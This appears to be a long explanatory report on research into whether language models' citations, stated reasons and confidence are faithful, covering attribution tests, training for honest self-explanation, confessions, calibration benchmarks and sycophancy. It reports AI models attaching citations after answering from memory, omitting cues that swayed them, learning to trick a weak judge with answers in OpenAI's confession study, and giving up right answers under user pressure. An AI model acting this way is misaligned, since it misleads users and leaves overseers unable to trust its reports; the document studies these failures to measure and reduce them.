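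A model can cite a real source and still misdescribe it. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model read court judgments, listed the legal sources each judge cited and described how the judge used them. Software first removed invented citations. Human annotators then found that only about 80% of the remaining descriptions were accurate, even though the model had the full judgment. The test concerned judges' citations rather than an assistant's support for its own claims, but both tasks require the model to work out what a source contributes to an argument.

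It is harder to establish whether the assistant used a source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) defines a citation as faithful if the document causally influenced the statement. A citation can be correct but unfaithful if the model answers from memory and then attaches a document that fits.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They had a model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer a question from five retrieved passages and cite one passage for each sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but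 cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

The citation moved to the planted passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents built from the same model and trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, so any benefit is probably smaller than that.

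Khan and Bhuyan's experiment measures how often four matching words are enough to draw a citation away from a suitable source. They describe the result on Wikipedia questions as about one unfaithful citation in seven, but a model that writes from memory and then chooses a source by its meaning would keep its original citation and pass the test. The true share of citations whose sources played no part in the answer could therefore be much higher.

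They also show how easily such a test can give exaggerated results. In another version, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Because of that choice, the model cited the passage every time even without the planted words. With them, it cited the passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, so that high rate isn't evidence that the planted words led the model to cite it.

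A gardener who asks an assistant whether yellowing in older leaves indicates a nitrogen shortage can read the page it cites, even if the assistant didn't use that page to reach its answer. But if the assistant answered from memory and then looked for a page that supported the answer, the citation is not evidence that it considered pages that contradicted the answer.

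## Can training make stated reasons more truthful?

Developers can reward a model for accurate confidence because they can check whether its answers are correct, but they have no answer key for the true reasons behind those answers. They also can't write one set of correct reasons for every model, because the same remark in a prompt may change one model's answer but not another's, and further training may change which remarks affect a model.

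Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence of the true reason. They can estimate which words an answer depended on, introduce a cause themselves, or remove one and measure what changes. OpenAI has tried a different approach, in which the model writes a separate report and is rewarded for being honest in it.

### Explanations built from influential words

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used it to write training examples. They hid each word of a text in turn and measured how far the model's probability for its own answer fell. If a model is 90% sure that "I hate waking up early" is negative, but 50% sure once "hate" is hidden, the influence of "hate" is 0.4. If no other word causes a larger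 drop, "hate" becomes the explanation the model should give.

The model could name this word, copy the sentence with the word blanked out, or replace the word so that the answer should flip, as in "I love waking up early." An explanation passed the test if making the edit it implied changed the model's answer. The researchers trained two open models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on three tasks: judging the mood of tweets, judging how one sentence relates to another, and sorting news headlines by topic.

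The pass rate rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. On tweets, the larger model's rate rose from 14% to 26% for naming the word, from 11% to 20% for blanking it out and from 30% to 60% for replacing it. But on sentence pairs, its rate for replacing a word fell from 24% to 19%. Training on correct answers to the same tasks, without explanations, mostly did not improve the models' explanations.

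Some of these rates are low because a single word often doesn't decide an answer. Even the explanations used to train the larger model named or blanked out a word that changed its answer on only 30% of tweets. The trained model came fairly close to that limit.

The gains also spread between styles. On tweets, the larger model got better at blanking out and replacing important words after learning only to name them. Those outputs look quite different from naming a word, so the model had learned more than a format. Transfer between tasks was weaker. Learning to name the important word in tweets raised the pass rate by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 points on headlines. Models that had learned the other two styles did poorly on new tasks.

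The training examples and the test both depend on editing single words, so the test mostly measures the skill that the training taught. Users also usually want much more than a single word. The gardener could learn from it that "old" mattered, but not that a plant short of nitrogen moves the nutrient out of its old leaves.

### Planted and measured causes

Researchers who plant a cause of a model's decisions know exactly what that cause is. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented decisions for 100 characters, each of whom always chose between two options of the same kind, such as two condos for Macbeth. Each character had random weights, from −100 to 100, for five features such as ceiling height. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in the training text, so the models could learn them only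 from the choices.

The team then used new choices to infer the models' weights, and asked the models in separate conversations to state them. Finally, it trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models stated and the weights they used, where 1 is a perfect match. The last two rows cover 100 new characters for whom the team had planted no weights.

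| Weights to report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Model's own, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Model's own, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' guesses at the planted weights were nearly worthless, so common sense can't explain how well the fine-tuned models reported them. Training GPT-4o on reports raised the correlation for its stated weights from 0.54 to 0.74, which means the share of the variation they accounted for rose from about 29% to 55%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

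The improvement on the models' own weights is the more useful result, because nobody plants the causes of an ordinary answer. It is also harder to interpret. A model's idea of what Jean Valjean wants in a breakfast cereal presumably follows ordinary tastes, so the model could use common sense to help describe its own choices. The team also did not test whether the models were introspecting. Learning to choose as Macbeth does may have taught them, as a side effect, to say what Macbeth values.

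Researchers can also measure causes that they didn't plant. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, then recorded whether and how its answer changed when they removed the hint. They trained the model to predict the result, for example that its answer would change to B. Its predictions were exactly right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% afterwards. A Llama model of about the same size, trained on the same records of Qwen's behaviour, reached 58.1%. The gap suggests that Qwen used information about itself that Llama lacked, but Llama's score shows how much another model can learn from examples alone.

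Qwen also predicted the effects of changes inside its own network better than Llama did. The team replaced part of Qwen's internal activity on a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of" with its activity on "Rome is the capital of", and trained both models to predict the effect on Qwen's output. Qwen was right 64% of the time and Llama 54%. Without training, Qwen was right only 5% of the time.

Records like these describe the model's behaviour before it learned to explain itself. Training changes the model, so its explanations might still describe its old behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling* by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with an extra term in the training objective to keep its other answers close to the original ones. Its behaviour still changed slightly. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations,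 the model described the new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of people's stories and 63% on refusals. Without the extra term, its behaviour changed more and its explanations matched its original behaviour better.

The model's explanations also covered behaviour it was learning at the same time. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions without explaining those answers, and 90.5% of the time it correctly described how removing a hint from the questions affected its answers. In a further experiment, this effect still appeared when only 70% of the training explanations matched the model's current behaviour, but not at 60%. If this holds more widely, a developer could collect explanations once and use them throughout training. So far, though, each model has learned to answer only one narrow kind of question about one kind of cue.

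*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) examines signals as small as the activity of one neuron, rather than the whole answers examined in *Introspective Coupling*. Models reported these signals better, especially on unfamiliar data, when their training included cases where researchers had altered the signals. The skill carried over to new positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers left out of training.

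### Rewarding reasons that admit an influence

A model that can answer a direct question about a hint may still leave the hint out when it explains itself. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found this in two models with 8 billion parameters, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model says Jordan wants to be helpful. With the word "secretly" added, the model says Jordan wants to take the credit.

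Cheah and colleagues first fine-tuned the models to say yes or no when asked whether such an addition had changed their answer. The models learned this well, with a correlation of up to 0.66 between their replies and the truth. But when asked to explain an answer, they often gave a generic explanation or denied that the added word had affected them.

Reinforcement learning worked better. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an addition that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. When the addition was an opinion, such as a teacher's view of the right answer, the correlation between an addition's influence and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 and 0.61 for Qwen3. When the addition was a single word, the correlation reached 0.54 and 0.40. Cheah and colleagues recorded only once, before training, which additions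 changed the models' answers, so part of the gain may have come from the models' decisions shifting towards that record.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) used a prediction test as a training reward. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts what it would have answered without a cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, repeating this until the prediction is correct, and then trains on the new version. The method was tested on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Before training, the second model detected 12% of the cases on sentence pairs in which a cue changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases.

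Asking a model to be candid was much less effective than training it. Hase and Potts gave a large Qwen model several instructions, including one that described the whole test. The best instruction scored 25 points lower than training on a 0-to-100 scale that combines detection with avoiding false alarms.

The method makes a model admit that it follows cues, but doesn't stop it from following them. In one case, a user had eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning. She asked whether this was a big deal and said she didn't think so. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her without giving her opinion as a reason. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, wrote that it would adjust its response to align with her perspective, and then agreed with her.

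The new reasoning may not describe the process that used to produce the answer. The model may have learned to decide differently, by forming its own view and then deferring to the user. Either way, a reader can now see that the user's opinion determined the answer.

### Confessions

An assistant that admits to a shortcut in its answer may earn less reward for that answer, so ordinary training can teach it not to mention shortcuts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking receives a request for a confession. The model then lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and names any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. Admitting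 to a broken instruction therefore raises the model's reward for the confession without lowering its reward for the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were incorrect. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it concealed or missed must be higher. For example, if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its violations.

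The reward model usually has no record of whether the answer broke a rule, so it has to judge the confession by the evidence in it. OpenAI thinks this works because a true account with evidence is easier to produce than a consistent false one. To test this, it trained a model using a weak judge, which the model could fool, to score both answers and confessions. The model learned to trick the judge with its answers, which got worse according to a stronger judge. But its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its violations. Confessing to the trick was apparently an easier way to earn the confession reward than inventing another trick.

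Almost all of the missing confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. That is reassuring about the model's motives, but it exposes an important limit for stated reasons. A model can find a miscounted sentence by rereading its answer, and so can another model. The effect of the gardener's remark about fertiliser leaves no such trace in the answer, and an assistant unaware of the effect can't confess to it. OpenAI's experiment tested whether a model admits to breaking instructions, which is easier to check than what produced a belief.

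### Persuasive reasons and true ones

Rewarding a model for the reasons it states may teach it to give reasons that satisfy whoever gives the reward. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable and persuasive explanation may still misrepresent how the model decided. Someone comparing two explanations of the tomato diagnosis would probably prefer the one about old leaves to "you mentioned that you own nitrogen fertiliser", even if only the second were true. Training on such preferences would teach the assistant not to mention the fertiliser in its explanations.

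Cheah and colleagues make a similar criticism of MARIO, a 2023 method that rewards an explanation for leading a judge to the correct answer. The method gives a high score to a good argument for the right answer, but may give a low score to an explanation that admits to a bias.

Their own reward does not depend on how convincing an explanation is. If an added opinion changed the answer, an explanation that leaves it out gets no reward, however well argued. They also trained on equal numbers of cases with and without an influence, so a model that mentions every addition, or none, gets the reward only half the time. They checked for a subtler trick, copying more of the question to be sure of including the right words, and found no clear increase. The explanations did become shorter, mainly when they mentioned no influence. A shorter explanation is less likely to name a false cause, but it also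 gives a reader less to examine.

A reward based on behaviour is only as good as the test it uses. Sun and colleagues trained models to do better on a test that inserts mistakes into their reasoning, and the models' scores on the paraphrasing test fell in 8 of 12 cases. They also read the reasoning that had improved on several tests at once and found that most of the improvement came from a closer fit between the reasoning and the answer. A closer fit makes an explanation more coherent, but a model could achieve it by giving better arguments for an answer it had already chosen.

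Training on the test that makes a model forget the knowledge behind a step improved scores on the other tests more reliably, in 47 of 55 cases. This may be because the test acts on the network itself, so a well-worded argument doesn't affect the result.

Rewarding the chain of thought could also encourage deception, and Plunkett and colleagues note that researchers widely consider it unsafe to train leading models directly on their reasoning for this reason. Hase and Potts do train on the reasoning, although they push it towards disclosure. OpenAI's confession reward applies only to the confession, and confessions still worked when the model had answered without any chain of thought.

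### How far the habit spreads

Training in candour seems to carry over more easily to new subjects than to new kinds of influence. After reinforcement learning, Cheah and colleagues' models did about as well on unfamiliar question sets as on familiar ones, with correlations of up to 0.69. But Llama trained on single added words reached a correlation of only 0.18 on added opinions. Training Llama on added opinions didn't carry over to added words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

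Hase and Potts found a similar limit. Their training worked well on persuasive cues that the model had never seen, such as a new way of suggesting an answer. With cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect, the combined score rose only from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for persuasive cues. Training on cues also didn't help the second model predict answers to ordinary related questions. When they trained on such questions directly, the second model's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points, and on two of the four question sets the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. A developer who has taught an assistant to admit that a user's opinion swayed it therefore can't assume that it will admit to being swayed by a warning.

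Larger models may generalise somewhat better. On unfamiliar cues, Qwen models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both had a combined score of 35 before training. After training, the smaller model scored 61 and the larger scored 70. However, a model with 30 billion parameters did about as well as the largest.

Teaching a model why honesty matters might make it honest in more situations than training it on particular cues. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell almost to zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the models' test scores but not their results in separate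 audits.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is less hopeful. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey tested whether a model gives truer reasons for its beliefs. A better character might make an assistant willing to admit that the bag of fertiliser swayed it, but the assistant would still need to know that this had happened.

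## Can an assistant say what would change its mind?

After reading the nitrogen diagnosis, the gardener might ask what would change the assistant's mind. The assistant could describe a different plant, saying it wouldn't have blamed nitrogen if the new leaves had yellowed first. It could also name evidence the gardener might still find about this plant. For example, a soil test showing plenty of nitrogen would lower its confidence from 70% to 20%.

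A researcher can check the claim about new leaves by changing the description and asking again in a new conversation. The researcher can check the claim about the soil test by giving the assistant the test result in the same conversation and asking for its confidence again. An assistant might pass one check and fail the other, because it sees the soil test result only after committing to a diagnosis.

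### Edits that would flip the answer

Researchers call a statement like the one about new leaves a counterfactual self-explanation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. When a doctor asks what would have led it to predict a low risk, the model answers that a pressure of 110 would have.

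Suppose the model switches to "low" at 128. Its answer is true, but it suggests that the pressure must fall by 25 points when 7 would be enough. An answer of 132 would be nearer to the switching point but false, because the model still predicts a high risk there. A good edit therefore has to flip the prediction and be no larger than necessary. If the model changes the man's age, cholesterol and blood pressure all at once, the doctor also can't tell which of them the prediction depended on.

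Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on simplified tables about income, house prices and heart disease. Each table had only two to four features, so they could ask a model about every combination of values and find the smallest edit that would flip its prediction.

When simply asked for an edit that would change the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. On heart disease, all of o3's edits worked, but on average they exceeded the smallest successful edit by half the span of the data. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time.

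When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models often made edits that were too small to work. On the income table, the share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tables, only 15% of the edits were the smallest that worked, compared with 3% without the instruction.

Neither unstable predictions nor poor arithmetic explains these failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. The reasoning models could pick the smallest of several edits at least 98% of the time. But in the 30 samples of reasoning the researchers read from a DeepSeek model, it never tried to predict its own answers and wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised the share of edits that worked only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues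 point out that common training methods never reward a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models classified film reviews and pairs of sentences, then tried to change their own classification of each text by editing it as little as possible. Larger models succeeded more often, with the share of edits that worked rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in model size. That rate can't continue for long, because the models already spanned about six doublings and the share can't exceed 100%.

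Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, perhaps because their task was harder. Finding the exact blood pressure at which a prediction switches requires knowledge of that particular model, whereas anyone who reads English can make a favourable review unfavourable by replacing "great" with "terrible". A model that classifies reviews as people do will then change its answer. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how much of the original text survived, so they don't know whether a smaller edit would have worked.

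When the models had to identify the reason for their classification before editing, their edits were smaller and closer to the words that human annotators had marked as relevant, but tended to flip the classification less often. A reader would probably have found these edits more convincing.

### How far evidence moves a belief

A soil test may shift the assistant's confidence without changing its diagnosis, so checking that kind of revision condition requires a measure of how far a belief has moved. Percentage points are a poor measure, because the same evidence moves a belief of 50% much further than a belief of 90%. Researchers instead use odds. A belief of 70% has odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. The *weight of evidence* is the change in the logarithm of the odds, often in units called decibans:

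weight = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

Ten decibans of evidence multiply the odds by ten, and three roughly double them. Doubling the odds raises confidence in a belief from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%.

Suppose a model is 70% confident in a research finding and says that a failed replication would lower its confidence to 35%. That would reduce the odds from 2.33 to 0.54, a shift of −6.4 decibans. Someone then shows the model a failed replication, and its confidence falls only to 60%, which reduces the odds to 1.5, a shift of −1.9 decibans. The model's revision condition overstated the shift more than threefold.

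This mismatch doesn't show whether 35% or 60% is the better conclusion. If the replication was small and badly run, the model may have been right to change its estimate only a little, and its only mistake was to predict a bigger change.

A reader can sometimes find an inconsistency in a revision condition before any evidence arrives. For example, a model might assign a claim 70% confidence, to be lowered to 35% if a replication fails, and put the chance of failure at 40%. Its confidence after a success should then be about 93%, because 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.93 is about 0.70. A stated confidence of only 75% after a success would be inconsistent with the other figures.

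### Updating on 96,000 hypotheses

To test whether a model updates its beliefs by the right amount, researchers need many hypotheses that they know to be true or false. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a collection of 96,000 such hypotheses built from published biological data. They concern how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits.

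One hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The researchers ask the model for the probability that the hypothesis is true, first with no evidence, then with one related result, then two, and so on up to 16. In one result, the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cells, and in another, it raised the gene's activity in skin cells. A real experiment that the model is never shown determines whether the hypothesis is true. Half of the hypotheses are true.

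For each new result, the researchers compared the size of the model's update with how much more often hypotheses were true after updates of that size. They compared only cases that started from a similar belief, and summarised the result as a slope. If the real odds are only 3 decibans better after updates of +6 decibans, the slope is 0.5. The model is overreacting, and halving its updates would make them right on average. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope above 1 means the updates are too small.

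Every model overreacted. The open model Qwen3-30B, answering without reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, where 1 would be correct, so its updates were about eight times too large. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 had slopes closer to 1, but still below it. Some of the measured overreaction is random variation in the probabilities a model states between attempts. But one model in the study always gives the same number for the same input, and its slope was 0.41, so random variation can't explain all of the overreaction.

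A model can overreact to single results and still learn little overall. After 16 results, Claude Opus 5's beliefs had moved only 1.4 decibans towards the truth on average, enough to take a belief from 50% to 58%.

The two frontier models ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but the probabilities they gave were too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. Always answering 50% would have produced a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), beating both models. The models may have sensibly assumed that few hypotheses would be true, since only about 9% of the original drug measurements showed a significant effect, but the researchers selected hypotheses so that half were true. In the data on genetic variants, where most published links are positive, Opus 5 scored 0.20. Telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their ranking worse.

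Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B with proper scoring rules and called the resulting models Ibis0. One version states a probability immediately, another reasons first, and a third, the classifier, computes the probability directly instead of writing it. The table also shows two tests of consistency. The order effect is the extra influence a supporting result has when it comes first rather than later. The conflict error is the difference between the shift when two opposing results are shown together and the sum of the shifts when each is shown separately. Both are in decibans, and zero is ideal.

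| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Order effect | Conflict error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, immediate | 0.334 | 0.66 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Ibis0, immediate | 0.193 | 0.77 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.73 | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.82 | +1.01 | 4.16 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.74 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.75 | −0.27 | 1.55 |

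Order hardly mattered for the frontier models. An effect of −0.27 decibans would turn 50% into 48%. The classifier made the best forecasts but had the largest order effect, and it combined conflicting results badly. A model that forecasts well on average may therefore still respond inconsistently to a particular piece of evidence, and a revision condition has to predict that response. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) also found that models' confidence behaved sensibly when the evidence only supported the right answer but became inconsistent when the evidence conflicted.

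Training improved the size of the updates too. The version of Ibis0 that answers immediately had a slope of 0.89, close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance. However, the slope leaves out the 68% of results after which its stated probability didn't change.

When the researchers left one of the three subjects out of the classifier's training, calibration on that subject still improved, but the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. Calibration may have improved partly because half of the hypotheses in every subject were true.

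### Choosing the next experiment

Igoe and colleagues also asked models something close to what would change their minds. Each model saw a hypothesis and 16 experiments with hidden results, and picked the experiment whose result "would most change your belief". The score was the drop in uncertainty, in bits, after the first result.

When models were asked directly to choose an experiment, the best model's choice yielded at most 0.062 bits, compared with 0.023 for a random choice, and Ibis0 did no better than the other models. But when software used Ibis0 to calculate the expected gain from each experiment, the chosen experiment yielded 0.155 bits, about 2.5 times as much as the best frontier model's choice.

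The calculation estimates how much an experiment would reduce the model's uncertainty, based on what the model would believe after each possible result. Suppose the assistant is 70% confident in its nitrogen diagnosis, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. It expects a soil test to raise its confidence to 90% with probability 0.6 and lower it to 40% with probability 0.4. The remaining uncertainty would be 0.47 bits in the first case and 0.97 in the second, or 0.67 on average, so the test is expected to remove about 0.21 bits. For each candidate experiment, the researchers used a second trained model to generate one supporting and one unsupportive hypothetical result.

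The 2.5-fold gain probably overstates the practical benefit. The researchers scored every choice by its effect on the Ibis0 classifier's beliefs, which favored the calculation because Ibis0 also did the calculating. When they instead tracked how quickly belief in the correct conclusion rose, the calculation was only slightly better than Opus 5's choices. Because the test measured Ibis0's beliefs, it also can't show whether Opus 5 knew what would change its own. Still, the result suggests that an assistant might better state what would change its mind if it first tried out imagined evidence on itself.

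### Equal confidence, unequal firmness

Dies and colleagues found that beliefs held with equal confidence can differ in how easily they change. One good reason is that some beliefs rest on more evidence than others. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 may both put the chance of heads at 50%. If both started with no view about the coin and the next toss is a head, the first person should move to 60% and the second only to 51%.

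*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used coin tosses to test whether language models' estimates reflect this difference. Nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, received the results of 64 tosses, followed by new tosses. The researchers used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses its earlier belief was worth, which should be 64.

When the models saw the 64 results written out, their estimates behaved as if they rested on between 20 and 53 tosses, depending on the model. When they saw only the totals, which carry the same information, the range was 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question also mattered. After a model read a stated chance of heads, its estimate might not move at all when the researchers asked one question, but behave as if it rested on 54 tosses when they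 asked an equivalent one.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep an answer but not the evidence behind it, and reread the text to work out how firmly to hold it. When the models first reasoned and wrote down the totals, their beliefs were worth between 58 and 67 tosses in either format. An assistant that writes out its evidence before updating might therefore revise its view more sensibly, but the evidence would have to be correct, because the models followed their written totals even when these were wrong.

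### Evidence and pressure

An assistant might tell a gardener that only a soil test would change its diagnosis, then abandon the diagnosis when the gardener asks, "Are you sure?" Even if a soil test would also have changed its mind, the assistant was wrong to say that nothing else would.

Models can both stick to an answer too firmly and give it up too easily. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. Choosing an answer raised a model's confidence in it and made the model less likely to change it. But the models also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted their answer than to advice that supported it.

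Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separately measured how four small open models responded to pressure and to evidence. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When its first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note with relevant facts, or stated the same facts as a personal opinion. The figures are averages over four sets of questions.

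| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a note | Corrected a wrong answer after an opinion with the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when given the facts. The pressure and evidence figures come from different questions, though, so they aren't strictly comparable.

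Training models to resist pressure often made them worse at using evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, preference training made Llama-3.1-8B give in to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but the model also corrected its errors about 50 points less often. Training on both skills together reduced the problem. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B improved at both skills on three of the four sets of questions, while Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure best at the start, improved at both on only one.

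*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer and larger models. Four models were given multiple-choice questions, each with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. The claim came either from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, and was correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. A test that measured only resistance to users would favour Opus 5, even though Opus 5 also did not adopt most of the trustworthy source's answers.

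Instructing models not to defer to users made them less likely to defer, but also less likely to learn from a reliable source. Removing a tiny set of weights from open models had the same effect, which suggests that the two behaviors partly depend on the same parts of the network. Models don't seem to defer mainly to please the user, since they followed a user's mistaken belief about as often when they were told that only an independent grader would see the answer.

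A user's claim is some evidence, though weak, so an assistant shouldn't always ignore it. The models took reliability into account to some extent. They followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record, and when a user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, the models tended to choose the source's.

The trade-off may also be avoidable. *SWAY* (2026) reports that a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet's tendency to agree with whatever a question assumed. In a test of the prompt on 100 questions, agreement with a claim still rose after supporting evidence and fell after opposing evidence.

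### How to train a revision condition

A developer could directly train a model to predict how evidence would change its confidence, though this is a proposal, not an established method. The developer would ask the model for a claim, its confidence in that claim, a piece of evidence that would change its view, and the confidence it would then have. The developer would then supply that evidence, record the new confidence, and penalise the squared difference between the predicted and actual shifts. In the replication example, the predicted shift was −6.4 decibans and the actual shift was −1.9, so the penalty would be 4.5², or about 20. If the model had predicted a fall to 58%, the penalty would have been about 0.1.

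Researchers have tried parts of this. Igoe and colleagues trained models to update well, but not to predict their own updates. Qwen3-8B learned to predict how its answer would change when researchers removed a hint, but not how it would change in response to new evidence. Rastogi gave models the facts they had named as missing, but did no training. In a pilot, models named a missing fact in 72.5% of cases when asked and 20.8% when not asked, and asking made no difference to their accuracy. Getting models to name missing facts should therefore be fairly easy.

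A model could earn this reward without giving useful conditions. It might name overwhelming evidence, such as a laboratory proof that the plant has plenty of nitrogen, and correctly predict that its confidence would fall sharply. This would be as uninformative as o3's choice of the largest house. It might also name something irrelevant and correctly predict no change. The developer could guard against both by also rewarding conditions that are reasonably likely to occur and would substantially change the model's confidence, much as the calculation of expected information does.

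The model might also learn to make its predictions come true. After predicting that its confidence would move to 35%, it could report 35% even if the evidence justified a different number. To prevent this, the developer could present the evidence in a copy of the conversation that leaves out the prediction, and separately reward confidence that matches the truth. The training should also include cases where the user only disagrees or adds an irrelevant fact, so that the model learns to keep its confidence the same when nothing it named has happened. These cases would have to be mixed with ones that contain real evidence, given what Ma and colleagues found about training against pressure alone.

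Measuring the actual shift is difficult too. A single stated probability is partly random, so the developer would need to average several. Different measures can disagree. In Rastogi's example of the rejected film, the added date of death changed the model's choice, but the probability it gave to that film in a separate test rose only from 5.5% to 7.9%. The irrelevant sentence, which hadn't changed the choice, raised it more, to 8.9%. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that asking models directly which way a forecast should move worked better than comparing their stated confidence before and after the news.

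The developer also needs evidence to show the model. EDB-Bio already contains real results that the model hasn't seen, but nobody has a soil test for most of the tomato plants that people ask about. The developer could invent a result but would have to choose how to present it. The coin experiments suggest that a table of measurements and a one-line summary could change the same belief by different amounts.

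## What do people do with stated confidence and reasons?

A gardener who reads "I'm about 70% sure your plant is short of nitrogen" still has to decide whether to buy fertiliser. Stated confidence and reasons help if they lead to *appropriate reliance*, which means following an assistant when it is right and not when it is wrong. Overreliance is following a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one.

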